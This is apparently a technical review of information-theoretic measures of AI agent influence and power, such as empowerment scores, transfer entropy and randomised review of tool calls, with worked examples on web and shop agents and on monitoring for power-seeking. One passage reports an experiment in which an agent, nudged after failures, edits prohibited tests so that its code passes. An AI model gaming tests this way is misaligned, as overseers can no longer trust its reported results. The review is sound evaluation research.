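The most direct evidence for monitoring comes from a modified version of Shopping Admin in which the agent started logged out. To log in, it had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

Song and colleagues compared EELMA's scores for typing valid and invalid login details. With scores first averaged within each run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits. For passwords alone, the figures were 0.154 and −0.112 bits. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, partly because the agents typed only 22 invalid ones. EELMA received no information that logging in was important, and the login itself earned no reward. An analyst could have used the scores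 to find these moments without already knowing to look for passwords.

The study doesn't show that the agent was seeking power. The agent needed to log in to do its assigned tasks, and the published instructions for WebArena agents include the address of the page with the passwords. When each action counted equally, valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords (0.448 against 0.210 bits), although a username alone gives no access, so the scores may partly reflect what the agent usually did next.

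### Why a predictable agent scores zero

Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the action:

I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

A fully predictable agent therefore has zero effective empowerment, just as it has zero directed information, whether its action deletes a company's records or does nothing. An operator could bring any agent's effective empowerment close to zero by making the model always choose its most likely next token, without changing the agent's tools or reducing its skill.

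The argument applies to the password study. Suppose an agent types a valid password half the time, and a valid password always opens the control panel. Knowing what the agent typed then gives one bit of information about whether the panel opens. That figure falls to 0.08 bits if the agent improves and types a valid password 99 per cent of the time, and to zero if it never fails.

The scores for individual actions are even less suitable for a monitor. For the agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a valid password scores log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits, because success was expected, while a failed attempt scores 6.64 bits. An alarm based on high scores would go off when the agent failed to get in. I calculated these scores from the definition; they don't come from an experiment. In the study, valid passwords stood out partly because the agents typed 244 valid and 265 invalid ones, so the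 outcome was uncertain.

An analyst could restore the missing variation by pooling transcripts from several agents. A valid password would then score highly if other agents often failed to enter one, but the score would depend on which agents were pooled. Drawing actions at random, as the 2005 definition does, also works in principle, but it requires new experiments in which the agent sometimes types the wrong thing on purpose, so existing transcripts would not be enough.

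Better agents usually scored higher in the games, probably in part because their goals varied from run to run. A good player moves left when the goal is on the left and right when it is on the right, so its moves vary even if it is always sure which way to go. This variation raises the score only if the predictors aren't given the goal.

### Whether the predictors know the goal

Suppose a customer asks the order-handling agent either to cancel one of the ten orders or to leave them all alone. All eleven requests are equally likely, and the agent always complies. If the text given to the predictors omits the request, the agent's messages seem to vary freely, and its effective empowerment is 3.46 bits, the maximum. If the text includes the request, every message is predictable and the value is zero, even though the transcripts are the same.

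Leaving out the goal causes another error, because the goal can influence both the current action and the later result. For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor might have to reach either the left or the right end, with equal probability, and always get there before the analyst checks its position. If the predictors aren't given the goal, the agent's first step predicts where it will end up, so the estimate is one bit. But the first step has no effect on the result, because an agent forced to start in the wrong direction would turn round and still reach its goal. Salge and colleagues' warning about common causes applies here, and collecting more transcripts wouldn't remove the error.

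In the games, Song and colleagues' example state descriptions for the paraphrase test give positions but no goals. The game scores probably include some of this false influence. The directly counted values probably do too, because counting uses the same states and actions, so agreement between the two methods doesn't rule it out.

In WebArena, each recorded step contains the page, the objective, the previous action, the agent's reasoning and its chosen action. What the score means depends on which of these go into the embedding. Including the objective brings a consistent agent's score towards zero, while leaving it out reintroduces the common cause. If the later text includes the previous action, then the text one step later repeats the action whose influence EELMA is supposed to measure. Even an agent with no working tools would then get a positive score, as happened when the whole transcript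 was the outcome.

### Negative scores and missing bounds

True mutual information is never negative, and neither is the average log ratio for a particular action, so the scores of −0.094 and −0.112 bits for invalid entries must be errors. Song and colleagues attribute them to limited data and the approximation. A predictor given the action can do worse than one without it, for example if it has learned a false pattern from a small sample.

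The unknown constants c₁ and c₂ are another possible cause. In the matching game, adding the same amount to all 256 scores for one situation leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so training can't determine that amount. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) notes that the best possible predictor can include an arbitrary term of this kind. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one can't put the learned scores straight into the formula for mutual information. EELMA, which that paper doesn't discuss, puts both predictors' scores straight into the formula.

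Myers and colleagues knew that their estimate might be off by a constant. This didn't affect their results, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which assistant is best, but it matters when somebody publishes the value in bits. They also train their model to match situations to futures as well as futures to situations, which under ideal conditions makes the error the same everywhere. The version that Song and colleagues publish trains the model in only one direction, so the error may differ from one action to another. In principle, these differences could account for part of the gap between valid and invalid passwords.

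The close agreement with direct counting in Gridworld suggests that the constants were small there. The problem also looks repairable. For any situation and action, the ratio P(o⁺ | o, a)/P(o⁺) averages exactly one over randomly drawn later observations, so an analyst can rescale the scores until they meet this condition. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, removes the constant separately for each query. Ryu and colleagues instead add rounds in which no candidate is the true match, which determines the scale of the scores. EELMA's method is designed to measure information beyond what is already known, but that doesn't automatically avoid the problem. The method in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) has the same aim and also leaves such a term undetermined.

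The true value can be lower than EELMA's estimate even without sampling error, although Song and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound. Poole and colleagues proved that the InfoNCE objective is a lower bound on mutual information, but EELMA subtracts one predictor's raw scores from another's, and those scores include unknown constants, so they aren't bounds. Subtracting one lower bound from another wouldn't guarantee a lower bound either. Suppose the current text and action together carry 3 bits about the future, and the text alone carries 2.5, so the action adds 0.5. Lower bounds of 2.9 and 1.9 would give a difference of 1 bit, which is too high, while lower bounds of 2.4 and 2.5 would give −0.1.

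InfoNCE bounds also have a ceiling equal to the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. Even when an action's effect is less than one bit, each bound has to cover all the information the current text contains about the future, which could exceed 8 bits on a large website. Both bounds would then be at most 8 bits, and the difference between them could miss the action's contribution entirely. The bound can also be too low when the true value doesn't exceed the ceiling. Ryu and colleagues show that when the true value is 2 bits, the bound can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 bits with 64.

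In the games, researchers can check for all these errors by comparing the estimates with values computed from counts. They can't do this in WebArena and τ-bench, because most combinations of page and action occur too rarely to count. Song and colleagues can compare those scores only with rewards. This tests whether the scores are useful for ranking agents, but not whether 0.71 bits is the right amount of influence. If EELMA overestimated every model's empowerment by half a bit, the correlations with reward would be the same.

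### The age of the tested models

The agents in these experiments used models released between 2023 and spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3. None of these models is current, and there appears to be no published replication on newer ones. The three OpenAI models completed only 5 to 17 per cent of tasks on each WebArena site.

Newer agents would provide a harder test. If an agent completes nearly every task in nearly the same way, the predictable-agent argument implies that its score should fall once the predictors are given the goal. A replication could run old and new models on the same tasks, with and without the goal in the text. It could also repeat some steps with randomly chosen actions to measure what those actions change.

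## Transfer entropy between streams of text

Song and colleagues relate single actions to later states, whereas transfer entropy applies to two streams of messages, one from the agent and one from the party it deals with. It is attractive for transcripts because it needs no list of world states, but it needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to get from text.

### Schreiber's formula

For a source J and a target I, Schreiber defines transfer entropy as

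T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, jₙ⁽ˡ⁾) · log₂ [ p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, jₙ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here iₙ₊₁ is the target's next value, iₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its last k values, and jₙ⁽ˡ⁾ is the source's last l values. The denominator is the probability of the target's next value given only its own past, and the numerator is the probability given both pasts. If the source's past adds no information, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. The sum averages the logarithm over all combinations of past and next values, weighted by how often they occur.

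Suppose an agent writes "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, and a customer always repeats the agent's last word. The customer's past words don't help predict the customer's next word, but the agent's last word determines it. Transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit per message from agent to customer and zero from customer to agent.

The analyst has to choose k and l. Schreiber considers l = k and l = 1 the most natural choices, and says people usually prefer l = 1 because it takes less computation. If k is too small, the source can get credit for information the target already had. Suppose the customer's answers repeat the pattern yes, yes, no, no, and the agent only repeats each answer one message late. With k = 1, the customer's last answer doesn't determine the next one, but it does when combined with the agent's latest message, which repeats the customer's previous answer. Transfer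 entropy from agent to customer is therefore 1 bit, although the agent has no influence. With k = 2 it is zero, because the customer's last two answers determine the next.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, recommend making k as large as possible to measure information transfer. To approximate a causal effect, they recommend including only the past values that directly affect the next one. An analyst who wants the causal effect must therefore already know much about what causes what.

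### Why text rarely fits the formula

Estimating these probabilities by counting requires the same histories to occur many times. Schreiber's simplest test used ten runs of 100,000 steps, with only two possible values per step. With k = l = 1, there are eight combinations to count. With the order-handling agent's vocabulary, streams of single tokens have 10¹⁵ combinations and streams of 50-token messages have 10⁷⁵⁰, while a long conversation might contain only a hundred messages.

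With so little repetition, counting can make the estimate too low or too high. If every customer message is unique, the estimate is zero however much influence the agent had, for the same reason that direct counting failed on the paraphrased game descriptions. Schreiber saw this effect in recordings of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing, where the estimates fell to zero at the finest resolution because the sample was finite. If the customer only answers yes or no but every agent message is unique, each agent message identifies an exact moment in the conversation and so seems to predict the answer perfectly. The estimate is then about 1 bit, even for a customer who answers at random and ignores the agent.

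Sorting messages into a few categories would produce more repetition, but the result would then depend on the categories.

The formula also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability of the next value given the last k values stays the same over time. A customer-service conversation moves from a greeting to a problem to a resolution, and "yes" has different consequences at each stage. These probabilities also change when tools and websites change.

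Finally, transfer entropy requires the source and the target to be separate processes. Heart rate and breathing are separate signals, but an agent and its environment write into the same transcript. If an analyst sorts the text by author, an error message that quotes the agent's call makes the agent appear to influence the tool. If the target is the whole transcript, its past already contains everything the agent wrote, so the agent's messages add nothing and transfer entropy is zero, given a long enough history. Empowerment had the opposite problem when computed over the whole transcript, because it was always at its maximum.

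### Prediction is not influence

Even with exact probabilities, transfer entropy wouldn't measure causal influence. Suppose two agents receive the same prompt, which contains a random list of yeses and noes. One agent writes out the list, one item per message, and the other does the same but starts one message later. Neither sees what the other writes, yet the transfer entropy from the leading agent to the trailing one is 1 bit per message.

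Schreiber's remedy is to condition both probabilities on a known common cause. Given the prompt, both agents are fully predictable, so the transfer entropy falls to zero. But this works only if we know about the common cause and have a record of it. In the sleeping patient, more information seemed to pass from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but Schreiber acknowledged that both might be responding to an external trigger.

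Transfer entropy can also be close to zero where influence exists. Lizier and Prokopenko studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch between two states according to their own state and their neighbours'. In much of the row, the cells repeat a regular pattern, so a cell's own past is enough to predict its next state and the transfer entropy from its neighbours is close to zero. Yet changing a neighbour's state would change the cell's next state.

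To measure that effect, Lizier and Prokopenko used information flow, which is based on what happens when someone sets a cell's state rather than observing it. Information flow from a cell's left-hand neighbour averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, corrected for the other neighbour, was 0.193 bits when k was 16 and 0.521 bits when k was 1. Without that correction, they found positive transfer entropy from a cell too far away to have any effect.

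An agent that sends a payment reminder every Monday to a customer who pays every Tuesday would score zero for the same reason. The customer's past payments predict the next one, even if the customer would never pay without the reminder.

Transfer entropy can also mismeasure influence when causes combine. Suppose two agents each send the warehouse a random yes or no, and the warehouse ships an order only if the answers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or. Each answer on its own leaves the chance of shipping at one half, so transfer entropy from either agent is zero, even though changing either answer alone always changes the result. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use this rule in *Information Flows?* to show that transfer entropy can miss influence. If the analyst conditions on the other agent's answer, the measure assigns 1 bit to each agent, or 2 bits in total, although the result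 contains only 1.

James and colleagues also object to some positive values of transfer entropy. Suppose a button switches a lamp between red and green, the agent presses it at random half the time, and the lamp's starting colour is random. Transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit. But the presses reveal the lamp's new colour only in combination with its previous colour, so James and colleagues deny that the bit comes from the button alone. Their objection matters for tracing where information came from, but it matters less for deciding whether the agent can control the lamp, because it can, and its one-step empowerment is also 1 bit.

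They trace both problems to the way transfer entropy combines unique information, which only the source provides, with synergistic information, which the source and the target's past provide only together. Directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies and has the same flaw. Partial information decomposition tries to separate these two parts from each other and from redundant information, which the source and the target's past each provide. With two sources, though, it has three equations for four unknowns, so here too the values depend on a choice, in this case how to define one of the unknowns. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that researchers have proposed many definitions, that some rest on incompatible principles, and that none is best for every purpose.

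### Probabilities from a language model

The main attempt to adapt transfer entropy to text is semantic transfer entropy, which Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, designed for conversations between people. A language model gives a probability to any continuation of any text, including text nobody has written before, so histories no longer have to recur. For a source Y, a target X and any other participants Z, the measure is

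STE(Y→X) = average of log₂ p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(X | X⁻, Z⁻)

X is the target's next message, and the minus signs mark earlier messages. The language model scores X twice. Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, and on the second pass the software blocks it from X to the source's recent words. The drop in the score, divided by the number of tokens, gives the result in bits per token.

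Goodall and colleagues applied this to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. They found 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. They also analysed 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist is supposed to draw out the client's own reasons for change. As they had predicted, therapists had more predictive influence on clients in the 23 low-quality sessions (1.62 bits per token) than in the 110 high-quality ones (0.76). They repeated both analyses with two other language models.

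| Estimating model | Persuader to persuadee | Persuadee to persuader | Therapist to client, low quality | Therapist to client, high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 1.70 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 0.11 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.61 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 0.87 |

Each difference has the same direction in all three models, although the therapy result narrowly misses statistical significance with Phi-3-mini. The sizes vary considerably, and Goodall and colleagues say that absolute values are not comparable across models. They recommend using one model throughout a study. The measure may therefore be suitable for comparing speakers, but the value of 1.70 bits depends partly on LLaMA.

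An imperfect model can also push the estimate in either direction. If its errors cost it some extra bits per token in each condition, then

estimate = true value + extra bits without the source − extra bits with the source

If the model handles the masked text badly, the estimate will therefore include influence that isn't there. This is a real risk because the correct probability without the source averages over everything the source might have said, while masking leaves a gap in a text that contained the source's words. Some information can also leak past the mask, since the model still processes the target's earlier messages with the source's words visible.

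The persuasion result is lopsided enough to raise this suspicion. With the whole conversation visible, the models' loss was about 4 bits per token on both parties' messages. Hiding the persuader's messages raised the loss on the persuadee's by more than 40 per cent, while hiding the persuadee's messages raised the loss on the persuader's by only about 1 per cent, although persuaders surely respond to what people tell them. This may be because language models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens of any text, whatever they are. If the persuader usually speaks first, hiding those tokens could worsen the predictions of all three models for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Swapping the speaking order would test this.

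Goodall and colleagues found that a related measure, which splits up the information that two premises give about a claim, depends on how text is hidden. Masking a premise instead of deleting it raised one premise's apparent information from 0.84 to 6.68 bits per token and changed the average synergy from positive to negative. They attribute this to differences in text length, which can't arise in semantic transfer entropy because both of its predictions use the same text. But as they define it, the masked version of the related measure also keeps the text the same, so their explanation doesn't fully rule out a similar problem in semantic transfer entropy.

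Masking attention doesn't work equally well on every kind of model. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between language models debating a question. This removed essentially all the measured influence in two models but left about a fifth in a third, which also carries information from earlier text through layers that an attention mask can't block.

Even an accurate transfer entropy value wouldn't show that anyone was persuaded. In the charity conversations, semantic transfer entropy had no detectable relationship with whether people donated. Goodall and colleagues accept that interpreting it causally requires stationarity, no hidden common causes and a well-specified model. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) describes next-token prediction in general as statistical prediction without intervention, so estimating the probabilities with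 a language model doesn't remove the need for these assumptions.

### When the statistics drift

Estimates of transfer entropy are rarely exactly zero, so analysts usually test whether an estimate could be due to chance. They shuffle the source's values many times, recalculate the transfer entropy each time, and check whether the original estimate is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the test should give a false positive for about one in twenty pairs of unrelated streams.

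*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) paired simple learning programs from separate runs, so that neither could have affected the other. The shuffling test still detected influence nearly every time. Each program tried random actions often at first and less often as it learned, so an action typical of early training in one program indicated that the other was probably early in its training too. This gradual change was enough to make one stream predict the other. Shuffling the whole series destroys the shared timing, so the real transfer entropy looks unusually high compared with the shuffled values.

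| How the test handles drift | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the whole series | 100 per cent | 99.95 per cent |
| Shifts the series in time | 100 per cent | 98.2 per cent |
| Drops the early training period, then shuffles | 3.05 per cent | 11.8 per cent |
| Shuffles only within blocks of time | 5.25 per cent | 5.50 per cent |

Shuffling within blocks works because the statistics hardly change inside a short block. It also detected 82.5 and 89.0 per cent of genuine links that the researchers added at one known strength. But false alarms still rose to 9.8 per cent in a version of the social dilemma with four learners. Ignoring small values would not reliably remove the false links, because they overlapped in size with the real ones.

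The programs weren't language models, but Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same failure from random sequences with a trend, so the problem doesn't depend on learning. Two unrelated service conversations that both move from greetings to thanks could also produce it. The remedy would be hard to apply to such conversations. The study divided 12,000 rounds into 16 to 256 blocks, but dividing a 40-message conversation into even 16 blocks would leave only two or three messages in each.

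### Groups of language-model agents

Related measures are easier to use when agents produce numbers. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), each agent in a group of ten proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they must take on different roles.

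Riedl measured how much information agents' current guesses gave about later ones, and how much of that information was available only from two agents together. To keep the estimates manageable, the main analysis reduced each guess to one of two categories and looked one round ahead. Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's later error only when the prompt told agents to think about what others might do. Success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions.

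Combining all the groups gave very strong statistical evidence of synergy, but only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, no more than chance would produce. The measure seems better suited to comparing large sets of groups than to assessing a single group. It also doesn't show which agent influenced which, since all ten received the same feedback. Random assignment of prompts does support the conclusion that the prompt changed how the groups coordinated.

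*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates a form of transfer entropy for agents that exchange text, from compact numerical summaries of messages, memory and tool results. The paper uses "causal" only in the sense of improved prediction.

Batra and colleagues get closer to measuring causal influence by comparing two versions of a task. In one, three copies of a model debate by reading each other's answers. In the other, they reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds but see only their own answers. Both versions use the same questions, so the questions can't explain a difference between them. The researchers then took agents that changed their answer and forced them to answer before writing any new reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 per cent of the changes in the debates were already settled at that point, compared with 22.3 per cent when the agents worked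 alone. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

### Randomising an agent's steps

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise individual steps within a run. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, the harness records the history so far and in effect flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, it either executes the call directly or first sends it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which can approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The agent then carries on. For a history h, the effect of a review on the final outcome Y is

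b(h) = E[Y | h, review] − E[Y | h, no review]

The coin has the same role as the random source of actions in the 2005 definition of empowerment, so a hidden plan or shared prompt can't create a false effect. The method doesn't need stationary statistics or access to the agent's internal state. Identical histories don't have to recur either, because an analyst can average over, for example, all proposed cancellations.

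A review can change which calls the agent makes later, so the analyst must also specify how later calls are reviewed. Sawarni and colleagues define one effect for when later reviews remain random and another for when there are no later reviews. They also compare a policy of reviewing every call of some type with never reviewing anything. Only the effect with random later reviews follows directly from the coin flips. Their estimates of the other two rely on extra assumptions about how effects vary with the history.

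On τ-bench's retail tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's order cancellations and item changes increased the chance of success, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data made almost no difference on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped. The researchers also tested nine review policies directly, with 456 runs each. Eight of the nine results fell within the range they had estimated from the randomised runs.

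Another experiment measured influence on the agent itself. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at each programming problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, it received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The encouraging message raised the rate of rule violations by 3.3 percentage points when it came after the first failure, and by 9.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 15.9) when it came after the fifth, with one attempt left. The effect was also larger when most tests already passed.

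These effects are in percentage points, but the same design can also give an estimate in bits. If 5 per cent of runs broke the rules after a neutral note, an increase of 9.4 points would mean about 0.02 bits of mutual information between the coin and the outcome. That figure can't exceed the capacity of the channel from the choice of message to the outcome, apart from sampling error. Choosing randomly between two of an agent's own actions would likewise give a lower bound on its empowerment. Sawarni and colleagues didn't do this calculation, and someone would still have to choose the actions and the outcome.

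The shop could apply the idea by randomly executing or blocking each proposed cancellation, preferably in a test copy, because otherwise half of customers' requests would fail. The result would depend on later calls. If the agent retries after a block and the shop lets all later calls through, the order is cancelled either way, and the measured effect on its final status is zero.

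## Reachable states compared with attainable goals

Writing a 20-token note gives the order-handling agent 332 bits of influence, while choosing which order to cancel, if any, gives it 3.46. But a customer who wants to cancel an order needs the agent to be able to cancel it, and writing notes can't do that. Whether bits of influence amount to power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the definition of empowerment leaves out.

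### A chain from success to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to goals through three inequalities. They write about a person helped by a robot, but the robot enters the proof only as part of the environment, so the bounds apply to any agent that pursues goals. Suppose the agent has one of N goals, all equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know which one watches how the state of the world changes. Then

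floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states. It measures how much the observer could learn about the goal by watching those states. Here, directed information is measured from the agent's actions to the states, and empowerment is the closed-loop version.

The floor comes from a simple way of guessing the goal. If the agent cancels order 3, the observer guesses that this was the request. As long as no outcome satisfies two goals, the guess is right at least as often as the agent succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can remain. In the simplest case, if x is the average failure rate, goal revelation is at least

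log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1)

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. For an agent that fulfils each of eleven possible requests 80 per cent of the time, the floor is 2.07 bits. It rises to 3.46 bits if the agent never fails, and is zero if the agent succeeds no more than one time in eleven.

The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through what the agent does. Directed information can be larger than goal revelation because it also includes random variation in the agent's behaviour that is unrelated to the goal. The third inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the agent's actual behaviour.

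The second step can fail for an agent that serves customers, because the customer also knows the goal. If the conversation counts as part of the state, the observer can learn the goal from the customer's first message, even if the agent never acts.

The four quantities can differ widely in the shop example. Suppose the agent may send one message, and the request is either to cancel one of the ten orders or to leave them all open. The state consists of the order statuses and the notes. The values in the table are in bits. They follow from the definitions and are not published results.

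| What the agent does | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils the request | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 335 |
| Writes a random note, whatever the request | 0 | 0 | 335 | 335 |
| Tries to cancel with a broken tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 335 |
| Finds the tool broken and records the request in a note | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 335 |

In the last row, anyone who reads the database can tell what the customer wanted, but the order is still open. Empowerment is the same in all four cases.

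### Influence without success

In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, maximising empowerment makes every goal unattainable. A person in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches wants to enter one particular room. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or lock the rooms and free the switches.

With the switches free, the person can at each step flip any one of them or wait. Over three steps this gives 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of the four at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore lock the rooms. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

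Goal revelation would identify the right choice here, since it is 2 bits with the rooms open and zero with them locked, but it fails in another example. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface achieves the chosen one 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it produces the same failure whichever goal the person had. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone then swaps the controls, pursuing either goal produces the other goal's outcome. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal as well as before, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

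Swapping which action leads to which state doesn't change empowerment either. If a software update shifted every order number in the shop by one, an agent that didn't notice would cancel the wrong order every time, but its empowerment over order statuses would still be 3.46 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that they hadn't designed to cause trouble. Each environment had 50 states. In each state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, every outcome was a possible goal, and the agent always took the action most likely to achieve its goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

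The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8 per cent. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the measures are more closely related than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, although it describes the rates fairly. The state with the highest goal revelation was also, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment, which suggests that the measures mostly agreed on which states were good even though they often disagreed about which was best.

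These conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the controls. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was also lower in larger environments, falling from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. A language-model agent has far more possible actions and outcomes, and most of those outcomes are nobody's goal.

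For deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound, which allows goals to overlap. It is calculated from logs of how often the agent fulfils the request and how many of the listed goals an average run satisfies, intended or not. For the agent with the 80 per cent success rate, it again gives 2.07 bits. But an operator who can calculate this bound already knows the success rate, which is more direct evidence of what the agent can achieve. An agent that reliably did the opposite of what people asked could also get a positive value.

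### A theorem from empowerment to reward

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* goes in the other direction, from empowerment to success. Song and colleagues cite it in support of their hypothesis that empowerment is a proxy for general capability. For a sufficiently long horizon, it states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted. J is the agent's average reward over all the goals it might have, e is about 2.72, and β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. If the theorem is right, effective empowerment of E guarantees that J is at least (e/β)√E. The locked rooms don't contradict the theorem, because a person who keeps trying locked doors has no effective empowerment.

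The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent is near-rational, meaning that the probability it takes an action grows exponentially with the action's expected reward.

The proof has two steps. First, far enough into the future, the probability of each state depends on the agent's goal and no longer on any single early action, so an action can predict the distant future only by revealing the goal. Second, a near-rational agent's actions reveal much about its goal only if some actions lead to considerably more reward than others, and Myers and colleagues use this to relate the information to reward.

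The first step implies that, in the long-horizon limit, E contains nothing that the action causes, only false influence that comes from the goal, as in the earlier corridor example.

The uniform-reward assumption requires a list of states and treats them all as equally important. If the shop's states include the notes, nearly all of a randomly drawn reward depends on the wording of notes, so a high average reward means that the agent is good at writing arbitrary text. If the states are only order statuses, a high average reward means that the agent is good at cancelling orders. The theorem doesn't specify which list of states to use.

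Song and colleagues drew the goals in their games at random from the free squares of the grid or the 81 arrangements of disks, so the games come close to meeting the assumption. The tasks on their test websites don't, which may be one reason the correlation with reward was less consistent there.

Cancellations in the shop are permanent, so the agent can't return to earlier states. A near-rational agent makes occasional mistakes, so given unlimited time it would eventually cancel every order, whatever its goal. Effective empowerment therefore approaches zero as the horizon grows, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

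Myers and colleagues point out that resets satisfy the assumption automatically if they can restart the environment in any of its states. A sandbox that always restores the same database doesn't meet this condition. Resets that do meet it would still erase the effects of everything the agent did before them. An action could then predict what happens after a reset only through a goal that carried over, so if every episode had a new goal, the action would predict nothing past the reset.

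The assumption of near-rational choice rules out the swapped controls, because an agent that chooses well must know roughly what its actions do. But finding out whether an agent knows this is much of the purpose of a capability evaluation. Some of the agents that Song and colleagues tested clearly fell short of the assumption, such as the one that wandered off to outside websites and the small models that invented tool calls. Song and colleagues also warn that more options don't always mean more capability, since one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

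More rational agents don't get a stronger guarantee, either. For a given effective empowerment, doubling β halves the reward that the theorem guarantees.

The inequality can also fail when all three assumptions hold. One counterexample is the lamp with two reliable buttons, where each goal assigns random values to red and green. Each press determines only the next colour, which hardly matters over a long horizon, so a near-rational agent presses almost at random. With a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 1, √E is about 0.07 (with E in nats), but (β/e)J is only about 0.0003. The proof compares the limits of the two sides as the horizon grows. Here both limits are zero, so the comparison doesn't show which side is larger before the limit.

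Song and colleagues define J differently, adding a bonus for unpredictable actions. With this bonus, the inequality does hold for the lamp, but the bonus is about 69 and the reward is 0.0008, so the theorem no longer guarantees a useful amount of reward. Neither paper reports these figures, which come from applying the two papers' definitions. They don't affect the correlations that Song and colleagues measured, but those correlations have to serve as evidence without the theorem's support.

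### Power as the ability to attain goals

A more direct approach is to put goals into the measure. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this for people whom an AI system is supposed to help. For each goal g on a list, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. They call this probability C and define individual power as

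I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

The exponent ζ determines how strongly the measure favours reliable success, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so a person who can choose between two outcomes has 1 bit. If a coin toss decides between the same two outcomes, each has probability one half whatever the person does, and their power is −1 bit.

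The formula also works for the order-handling agent and its eleven possible requests. Ignoring delay, the agent's power is 3.46 bits if it always succeeds and 2.82 bits if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If its model always refuses to cancel orders, its power is zero, because it can fulfil only the request to leave them alone. The notes add nothing to the agent's power unless a goal on the list mentions them.

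An analyst can measure how reliably an agent attains goals without listing the world's states. A goal is formally a set of states, but in practice the analyst only needs a test of whether the agent has attained it, such as the database comparison in τ-bench. The analyst can then give the agent each request many times and record how often it succeeds.

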